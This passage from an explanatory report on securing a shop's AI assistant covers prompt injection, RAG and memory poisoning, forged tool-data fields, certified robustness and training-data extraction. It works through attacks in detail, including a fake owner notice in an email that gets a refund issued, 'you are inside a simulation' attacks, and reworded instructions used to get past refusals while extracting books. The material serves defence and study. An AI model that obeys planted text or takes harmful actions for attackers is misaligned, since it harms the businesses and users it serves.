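The table is necessary because standard Unicode conversion treats the Cyrillic "a" as a separate letter and does not convert it. All these steps take almost no computing time. The same work found that a detector should be trained on uncleaned text and clean only the text it receives in use, because cleaning the training data removes attack examples the detector could have learned from.

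Normalisation damages some legitimate text. Removing accents changes customers' names, and replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would scramble an email in Russian. The shop can keep the original text for names and addresses. Keeping it also lets the shop compare it with the normalised version, and a large difference is a warning sign. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends making this comparison, recording what changed, and making sure that the safety filter and the main model treat unusual characters the same way. Otherwise the filter may approve text that the model reads differently.

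A spelling corrector guesses which word the writer meant. *Robust Natural Language Processing* lists this kind of word recognition as a defence. It should help with typos as well as attacks, but it may also change a product name or dialect word into something the writer did not mean.

Neither method does much about a fluent rewrite, which contains no strange characters or misspellings. Bethany and colleagues based a defence on the complicated sentences and hedging they had seen in successful rewrites, and it cut the success rate by up to 65%. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for other patterns.

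### Limits on length and number

Rate limits restrict how many requests one person can send, which makes attacks that need many queries impractical. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries for each long film review, and few customers send a shop that many emails. But Bethany and colleagues' attack needed at most ten, and anyone can get around a limit by opening several email accounts.

Length limits cap the tokens the model may read or write. The cap in the ReasoningBomb simulation was too high to protect other users. A furniture shop could set a much lower one, since few questions about furniture need 32,000 tokens of reasoning. But if the cap is too low, the model runs out of tokens on a legitimate but complicated complaint, and a person has to take over. A daily spending limit protects the shop from a huge bill, but once an attacker uses it up, the assistant stops working for everyone.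 Limits per sender and per request should therefore come first. An agent also needs a limit on the whole task, because malicious tools can raise costs through repeated calls, by up to 658-fold in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026).

### What a certificate guarantees

The defences described so far may fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Certified robustness means proving mathematically that no attack of a certain kind can change the label a classifier gives a text. One way to get such a proof is randomized smoothing, in which the classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the text and the most common label is used.

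Suppose the shop's classifier receives a 100-word email. The system makes many copies, each with ten random words left visible and the other 90 masked. Now an attacker replaces two words. The chance that a copy hides both of them is

90/100 × 89/99 ≈ 0.81

Such a copy is the same with or without the attack, so it gets the same label. The attacker can therefore affect at most 19% of the copies. If more than 69% of the copies are labeled "complaint", that label will still have a majority after any two replacements.

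In general, if an email has h words, each copy shows k of them and the attacker replaces d, the largest share of copies the attacker can affect is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The label is safe if its share of the copies is above ½ + Δ.

This protection takes a lot of computation because the classifier may have to run hundreds of times per email. Each run uses only a tenth of the words, so the classifier will make more mistakes on ordinary emails. Using half the words would improve accuracy but break the guarantee, because two replacements could then affect 75% of the copies. The system also estimates the shares from a sample, so the proof holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

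The guarantee covers only the changes it assumes, which here are replacements of up to two words. It may not cover a rewritten sentence, where nearly every word can change. It also ensures only that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a complaint for junk, the method can certify that the complaint will still be labeled junk after those replacements.

Recent work on certificates includes *S-GBT* (2026), on word replacement, and *CluCERT* (2025), on smoothing for large language models. The shop could use a certificate for sorting emails, where a vote can choose among three possible labels. A written reply has no fixed list of labels to vote on, so this method can't certify that the assistant will answer two versions of the same email equally well.

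## Instructions hidden in web pages, emails and tool results

In a prompt injection, the attacker writes something that looks like an order from a person the assistant should obey, such as the owner of the shop that uses it. This differs from a customer with a moving story who asks the shop's assistant for a favour.

### From an email to a refund

Suppose a fraudster who once bought a table emails the shop to ask how long chairs take to arrive. Further down, the email contains a paragraph in the style of an internal notice. It says that the owner has approved a refund for the table and that the assistant should issue it before replying. The attack then goes through the same steps as any other email:

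1. The application fetches the email and looks up the delivery policy, the order record and the note on this customer.
2. It puts all of this into the context window, after the system prompt.
3. The model has learned to act on text phrased as an instruction, and the fraudster's paragraph resembles the shop's real instructions.
4. The model writes a request to the refund tool, with the order number and the amount.
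5. The payment software pays, because in the shop's first version it accepts any request.
6. The application adds the tool's confirmation to the context window, and the model writes a friendly reply about chairs.

Every program did what its developer built it to do, and nobody broke into anything. The summary on the staff page might describe a customer who asked about delivery and received an approved refund, so a busy employee would have little reason to look further.

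This email is a borderline case of indirect injection, because its sender is both a customer of the assistant and the author of text that the application fetches. The product sheet with a manufacturer's hidden sentence is a clearer case, because an innocent customer could trigger the attack by asking about the product. The delivery note in an order record is another route, and its text reaches the model as a lookup result.

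### Where the idea came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was a user typing into a chatbot. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Bing's chatbot could read the web page a user had open, and text on the page that the user couldn't see affected its answers.

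Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can put it on a public page where a search may retrieve it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it into the chatbot. The attacker can also use a short injection to make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves less text to notice.

In early 2023, most assistants could do little more than search and talk, so an attacker usually had to deceive the user to do harm, such as by making the chatbot give a false summary, recommend a scam website or ask for a password. Greshake and colleagues warned that this would change as developers connected models to other software. For example, an email assistant could read an injection and send copies of it to other people, whose assistants would do the same.

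Agents have since made such attacks practical. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post from the security company Forcepoint, Sewani considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise pages, but a far more valuable target if it can send email, run commands or make payments. A more capable agent can also carry out a more complicated attack, because the attacker may only have to state a goal and let the agent work out the steps.

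### Why databases have a cure

The shop's website might have a form where customers look up an order by its number. A careless programmer could build the database command by joining fixed SQL to whatever the customer types. A customer could then type SQL that changes the command to, say, list everybody's orders.

Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. They send the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out which operation to perform. The customer's text is sent separately and can only fill the blank. If it contains SQL, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks, so this also works against ones nobody has thought of yet.

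A language model has no equivalent step that settles what the instructions are before the data arrives. If the developer uses markers to label the email as data, an attacker can put fake markers in the email so that part of it seems to come from outside.

David C therefore proposed a different comparison in December 2025. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if it can be tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. They can normally repair such a program, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises making attacks less likely and limiting their damage. If an owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

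He also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, because companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. It took about a decade of breaches to make good defences standard.

### The case for a manageable risk

David C's argument explains why nobody can guarantee that an injection will fail, but the rate at which injections succeed has fallen for some models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, agrees that prevention is impossible in general but thinks that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". In the benchmark he discusses, an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT 5.6 Sol.

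The two positions are closer than they first appear, since David C also recommends measures that only make attacks less likely to succeed. Much of ordinary security works this way; banks, for example, have never eliminated card fraud, but they keep it low enough to stay in business. Whether the same approach works for prompt injection depends on how often attackers can try and how much harm each success does. A furniture shop that caps automatic refunds at a small sum could tolerate a 2% success rate, but a hospital whose assistant can change prescriptions probably could not.

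### A simulated workplace for testing agents

Many measurements of prompt injection use AgentDojo, a test environment from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace for team messages, a travel agency and a bank. Each has ordinary tasks for the agent, such as paying a bill, and attacker's goals, such as sending money to a stranger. The researchers paired every task with every goal in the same environment, which gave

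40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

In each case, the attacker's text is placed where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then compares the simulated accounts before and after the run to check whether the money moved. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because the injection might fool it too. AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met. The first two figures are needed because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

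In 2024, the best fixed-wording attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to complete the attacker's task even when they followed the attacker's instructions. AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

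Some current models resist the old wording completely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for eleven models on an adapted version of AgentDojo, with 949 cases per model. The attack success rate ranged from 0% for two of the models to 43.4%. But every case used the same message template, and a real attacker whose first message fails can write another. Testing a model's resistance to such an attacker requires trying new messages when earlier ones fail.

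### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A public competition in late 2025 let people attack the same models repeatedly. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several model developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

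The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each one, the attacker controlled one piece of outside text and had to use it to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes a marketing email meant to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

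In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final answer gave any sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues added the second check because users tend to read only the final answer. Many products provide a full record of the agent's actions, but it is often too long and complicated to check.

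Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models look considerably weaker when measured by scenario. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These figures exclude four trial scenarios. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

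The concealment condition also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those met the condition. The published figures imply that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. The higher figures are more relevant to the furniture shop, because the assistant's reply goes to the fraudster and the refund doesn't need to be hidden from him.

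### Capability and resistance

Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.31) between models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and how often attacks on them succeeded. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on higher-scoring models, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). The sample of 13 models was probably too small to detect anything but a strong link.

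Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. Larger Claude models resisted attacks better than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its resistance than its general ability does. A developer choosing a model for an agent should therefore look up its resistance to injection separately.

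### Attacks that work on many models

After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on strong models usually worked on weak ones too. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the American institute involved, also highlights this pattern.

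A criminal who practises on a weak model that anyone can download may therefore learn little about beating a strong one. But an attack that does beat a strong model probably works widely. In one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation. These attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the cause is a common weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions.

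When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A success rate of 0.5% therefore applies only while attackers are still searching for an attack that works. Once they find one, they can send it to every shop that uses the same model, with a much better chance of success each time.

Sixteen percent of the collected attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the attacks were written for the older model, which may explain part of the gap.

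### Who the conditions favoured

Unlike most criminals, the competitors knew exactly which action to trigger, could see which tools the agent had used, and could read the whole conversation before writing their text. The organisers asked providers to switch off the separate filters that normally screen for attacks. Most of the models also ran without their usual step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable. Of the collected attacks, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

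A fraudster who emails the furniture shop cannot see the context window and has to guess the refund tool's name. This may not hinder the attack much. In AgentDojo, attacks that correctly named the user and the model succeeded only 1.9 percentage points more often than attacks that used no names. Wrong names roughly halved the success rate, so an attacker who doesn't know the names would do better to leave them out.

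Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong because the concealment condition removed many attacks that did real harm. The competition also gave attackers one turn, while a fraudster can write to the shop, read the reply and write again.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection AI. It planned to use new scenarios and current models each time, so a lower rate in a later round could be due to harder scenarios or better models. It has also started a three-week contest against the agent software that companies deploy, which should be closer to real conditions.

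### What is already on the web

Competitions show what skilled people can do when paid to attack a system. To see what people do outside competitions, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers first searched for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of these matches were harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the page around it, and people checked the results.

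Many of the real injections were harmless too. Some were pranks meant to change an assistant's tone, and others were meant to add context to summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and Google thought the file-deleting commands it saw were unlikely to work.

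The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published only the relative increase, so the absolute change could be small. The search covered only known phrases and left out most social media, where people have also found injections.

In the same week of April 2026, Sewani published ten examples of planted instructions from live websites. Most were hidden from human readers in code comments, tiny transparent text or metadata. One gave an agent complete instructions for a $5,000 payment, and another asked for secret access keys. Others were less serious. One blogger wanted assistants to credit him by name and mention cows, and another site asked for a poem about corn. Sewani reports no case in which an agent obeyed the instructions.

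Sewani suspects organised tooling because the same wording appears on several sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study from the same month, found that most injections across thousands of pages came from a small set of templates. That fits Sewani's theory, but people copying jokes and examples from one another could also explain the repetition. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

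That summer, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites designed to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site advertised a fake Python package and used hidden keywords to rise in search results. Text placed off the visible screen gave agents step-by-step instructions for paying a small "licence fee". Zscaler suspected that the attacker kept the price at a few dollars to stay within agents' spending limits (quoted in SC Media, *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*).

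Zscaler tested the site on an agent with a payment tool, using 26 models, and four of them paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition. The site also showed human visitors a demand for payment, so an agent might have paid because it believed the false claim, without treating the hidden text as an order. The attacker does not seem to have earned much, since the wallet had received some payments but none for the amount the site requested.

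These searches cover only the public web. Nobody outside a company can scan its mailbox, order records or shared documents, and the company itself may not notice a well-hidden attack. No public figures therefore exist for the furniture shop's most exposed entry point, and the shop would have to search its own emails to find out whether anyone has tried such an attack.

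## False information in retrieved documents, tool data and memory

An attacker can make an assistant do the wrong thing by giving it false information, without giving it any instructions. If an attacker adds a false two-year returns period to a furniture shop's documents, the shop's assistant can follow its instructions perfectly and still refund an 18-month-old sofa. A filter for hidden instructions would miss the false claim because it is an ordinary sentence about returns.

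### How retrieval chooses what the model reads

Before the assistant can look anything up, the application splits the shop's documents into short passages called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the application turns it into a vector too and scores every chunk T against the question Q:

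S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for questions and texts, and Sim measures how close two vectors are. The few highest-scoring chunks go into the context window, and the model uses them to answer. The score measures relevance, so a false statement about returns can score as high as a true one.

A planted text has to be retrieved and then believed, which here means that the model gives the text's claim as its own answer:

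P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed | retrieved)

Suppose a shop's application retrieves a planted product sheet for 60% of questions about returns, and the model relies on the sheet in 70% of those cases. The attack works on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of these questions. If the shop adds several clear statements of its real policy, the application may retrieve them instead of the sheet, and they contradict the sheet when both are retrieved. If this lowers the two probabilities to 30% and 20%, the attack works on 6% of the questions.

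### PoisonedRAG and its successors

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built each planted text from a copy of the expected question, which gave the text a high retrieval score, and a passage of about 30 words that stated the false answer. They added five such texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia, and the system gave the false answer to 97 of 100 questions. Either part alone was less effective. Copies of the question were always retrieved but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. With only the passages, the system retrieved about half of the planted texts, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

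The set-up favoured the attacker because the system retrieved five texts per question, so the five planted texts could fill every place. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only if planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on stores containing more texts with the correct answer. They also tested CorruptRAG, a newer attack that makes each planted text more effective.

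| Document store | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG (stronger version) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 88% |
| With extra correct texts | 11% | 50% |
| With many extra correct texts | 3% | 20% |

PoisonedRAG started from 62% here instead of 97%, probably because a different model wrote the answers. In the original store, most questions retrieved only one correct text. A question about the furniture shop's returns policy would probably also retrieve only one, since the shop has little reason to state the policy in ten places.

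Attackers face two more difficulties in real systems. Splitting documents into chunks can cut a planted text in half, and customers may not word their questions as the attacker expected. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that both weakened older attacks considerably. They then trained a small model to write planted texts that still work when cut in two or matched against a reworded question. One text of about 31 words per question produced the false answer 88% of the time, and rewording the questions lowered this by only 7%. The rate stayed between 86% and 92% when different models wrote the answers.

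*DenialRAG* (2026) describes an attack for an outsider who can edit only one paragraph or page. The planted text names the correct answer, argues that it is wrong, and offers a false one instead. An attack's success also depends on the other documents in the collection. In a case study on 156,000 documents from a network security company, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that attacks written for other collections never worked, while attacks adapted to this one were always retrieved. The second result covers only retrieval, so it does not show how often a model would have believed the planted text.

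### Telling belief from mention

PoisonedRAG's success rate counts every reply that contains the false answer. Zou and colleagues found similar rates using human judgement, but this method can also count replies that quote a false claim to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one text per question and found the false answer in 60 of 100 replies. A second model, used as a judge, classified only 35 of the replies as endorsing it and nine as unclear.

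They also compared several defences, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to write the answers:

- TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and has the model compare the rest with what it already knows. Endorsements fell from 35 to 11.
- A defence based on agreement among sources has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. On another set of questions, it lowered endorsements from 42 to 20. When the attacker planted five texts per question, 57% of the replies that the judge could decide on still endorsed the false answer.
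- Two detectors looked for unusual patterns in the similarity scores. With one planted text, each caught 59 of the 60 replies containing the false answer. With five, they caught none of 96.
- A prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

The agreement defence and the detectors both assume that most retrieved passages are genuine, which is false when five planted texts fill all five places. TrustRAG resisted the attack better, but the judge could not tell whether 147 of its 200 answers to ordinary questions were correct. TrustRAG may therefore have avoided false answers partly by giving vague ones. The model tested is small and dates from 2024, so the cautious prompt might work better on a current one.

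### Controlling the document store

A shop can limit how many texts an outsider can plant. Dehghantanha counts the document store, and the software that adds documents to it, among the parts whose compromise undermines the whole system's security. Few people should therefore have permission to write to the store. Manufacturers' text still gets in when the furniture shop's staff paste it, so a second person should approve changes.

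Natanzi and Tang recommend lists of approved sources and labels that show where each text came from. With labels, the application can use only the shop's own policy to answer questions about returns, and use manufacturers' sheets only for facts such as sizes and materials. A false returns period in a product sheet would then never reach the model. Labels also improve the agreement defence, because the application can count five sheets from one manufacturer as a single source.

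Dehghantanha warns that a search that ignores access rights can return documents the user is not allowed to see. If the shop stored complaint letters with its product sheets, one customer's question could retrieve another customer's letter. The application should exclude forbidden documents before the search, since the model might reveal any text it is given.

None of these controls would catch an honest mistake. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) notes that retrieval sometimes makes answers less accurate when the documents are unhelpful or conflict with the correct answer. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 and leaves the old policy in the document store. Both versions match a question about returns and have the right label, so the assistant may quote either. The shop needs to remove the old version or give each policy an end date that the application checks.

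### Forged fields in tool data

Tool results mix facts supplied by software with text written by strangers. In an email, for example, the mail system supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an AI agent can mistake a stranger's text for facts supplied by the software.

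Many tools return their results in JSON, which uses delimiters such as quotation marks and braces to show where each field begins and ends. An attacker emailing a shop can make the body of the message imitate the end of one email and the start of another from the shop's manager. The mail program handles this as one email, but a model may mistake it for two.

A conventional program reads delimiters by fixed rules. If the body contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front, and any program that reads the result treats the mark as ordinary text. A language model instead learns from examples what the start of a new field usually looks like, so a close imitation can work. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones, and 38.8% with dollar signs instead. Across six models,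 complete fake records worked 31% to 43% of the time, and loose fake fields 12% to 20%. On web page data, the attack succeeded between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers also demonstrated attacks on six products:

| What the attacker forges | Affected products | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A button's identifier, in a product review | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | Tries to open more of a review and clicks "Buy Now" |
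| An author's name, in a comment on a software project | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Runs a stranger's command, taking it for the maintainer's fix |
| The record of an earlier tool call, in a description of proposed code | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Accepts code it has never reviewed |

The three web agents numbered the elements of a page in order, so an attacker could predict the number of the "Buy Now" button. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it used random identifiers. Asking the user for approval did not help much, because Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without naming the button, and the coding agents justified their actions with the forged facts.

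The attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives its data. This is easy to find out for open-source tools and harder for cloud services. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack works, but that his team had not heard of any fix. No one had publicly reported its use outside research.

### Why filters for hidden orders miss forged data

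Choi and colleagues compared forged data with ordinary prompt injection on a version of AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2. Of the 935 injections that contained instructions, 0.2% succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the 108 that contained forged data.

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter trained to recognise injected instructions, flagged 326 of the 935 and none of the 108. Another defence, AlignmentCheck, which examines whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks because the agent was still doing the user's task, only with false facts. It flagged the other 14 for human review, but gave the right reason for only one of them.

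Other defences worked better, at different costs:

| Added defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules on which actions the agent may take | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where each value came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Random tags work because an attacker can't guess the tag on a genuine field. They fail when the agent processes a whole list, for example by adding up payments, because the agent may include a fake entry even though it has the wrong tag. Removing all punctuation that could imitate a delimiter also stops most attacks, but it damages web links and file names the agent needs.

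The furniture shop has a simpler option because a refund depends on only a few facts. The application can take the order's status and price directly from the order database and pass them to the payment software without sending them through the model. A forged record in an email could still lead to a wrong reply, but it would not reach the payment software. An agent that browses the web for many purposes doesn't rely on a short list of facts, so its developer can't protect it this way as easily.

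### False memories

An assistant's saved memories outlast the conversation, so a single document can affect its answers long after the user has closed it. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document or web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, including one that the user was 102 years old. He later planted a memory that made the Mac app send the user's future conversations to his server. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) cites a February 2026 Microsoft report that some people now plant memories for money.

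An attack on memory needs one more step than an attack on a document store:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(used | retrieved)

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured these steps using documents that a user might give an assistant, such as news articles and legal filings. Each document contained text meant to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. Saving the fact requires a hidden instruction, but the saved entry can look like any other preference.

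GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to change how it used tools, so the choice of model matters a great deal. When a separate program managed the memory, all three steps succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the tests of conversational behaviour.

The most recent study, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), followed the effects of one poisoned tool result through 155 series of tasks, some as long as 60 sessions. It tested five memory systems, which store information in different forms, such as separate facts or linked notes. All five were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the planted text to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

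Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the original false entry stays in memory, from propagation, in which the agent writes new entries based on it. At the furniture shop, a false note about a promised two-year returns period might lead to a refund after 18 months, and the assistant could then save a second note recording that the customer received it. If staff deleted only the first note, the second could still influence the next decision.

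### Keeping memory short and traceable

Few defences exist specifically for memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found no earlier work on defences against memory poisoning through tool results.

The shop can avoid much of the problem by saving only fixed fields, as long as its order software, rather than the model, fills them in. If the shop needs free text, it should keep each customer's notes separate and record which email each note came from. Staff could then find and delete everything that a fraudulent email produced, including later notes based on earlier ones.

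Customers should also be able to see and correct their notes. This would help an honest customer whose assistant had picked up a false preference from a document. A fraudster would be unlikely to report a false note that entitles him to a refund, so staff would have to review notes that affect money.

An expiry date limits how long an undiscovered false note can do harm. For example, the shop might delete notes after 90 days. A new note based on an old one should keep the old one's expiry date, or the assistant could keep a false claim indefinitely by repeating it in new notes.

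## Outputs that leak information or that other software runs

A reply from the furniture shop's assistant can reveal private information, such as another customer's address. It can also do harm when a browser or another program acts on it. The shop mostly has to prevent leaks by keeping information away from the model, and it has to prevent harmful actions by controlling what the receiving software does.

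Private information can leak from the model's parameters, the context window, the document store or the logs, and Natanzi and Tang point out that each needs its own defence. For example, a model that has memorised no private information can still reveal a document that the retrieval system should not have fetched.

### Text stored in the parameters

A model has memorised a passage if training has made it give that exact wording an unusually high probability. The passage is extractable if someone can get the model to print it. After a prompt p, the probability of a passage with tokens y₁ to yₙ is

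P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model prints a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model prints the whole passage in about 0.5% of tries. At 99% per token, it does so in about 61% of tries. Long exact copies are therefore rare unless every token has a probability close to 100%.

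The usual test for memorisation gives the model the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training passage and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. But attackers don't need to know the text in advance. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large number of texts with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Some of these contained people's names and contact details. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries and recovered more than 10,000 training passages, using a repetitive prompt that made it stop answering like an assistant.

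In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue, and kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

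| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the novel recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These shares count only long, nearly exact stretches of text. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a fair ranking. Most runs on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about it.

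### Memorised or merely predictable

A model can also reproduce training text because the wording is easy to guess. The shop's assistant could write "We are sorry to hear about your table" without having memorised any particular email.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, separate the two cases by running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training. When the missing part was ten tokens long, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, correctly completed 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8% of the unseen passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore not evidence of memorisation.

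To judge a single passage, the researchers compare its score, which is usually its probability, with the scores of N unseen passages:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, p is 0.01. A small p is evidence of memorisation, but a large p doesn't rule it out, because a different prompt might make the model output the passage.

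The comparison can also reveal memorised text that nobody could extract in practice. For some books, a 50-token passage counted as memorised even when the probability of Llama 3.1 70B generating it was as low as 10⁻²⁷, far too low for sampling ever to produce it. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is almost certain to output it within a realistic number of queries.

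### Was this text in the training set?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can itself be private. If a clinic trains a model on patients' letters, confirming that a letter was in the training set reveals that its author was a patient.

Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference attacks in 2017. They trained imitation models with and without a given record, then checked which group the target model resembled. Large language models are harder targets because they are trained on more text with fewer passes over it, so a single record leaves a weaker trace, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

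*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. Such a result gives little evidence of whether one person's email was in the training data. Newer attacks combine weak signals from many records to infer whether a model was trained on a whole dataset, which would help a publisher with thousands of articles more than someone investigating one customer.

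This should only partly reassure the shop, because its fine-tuning data is a small set of emails that the model may see several times. Repetition makes both membership inference and extraction easier.

### Why duplicates matter

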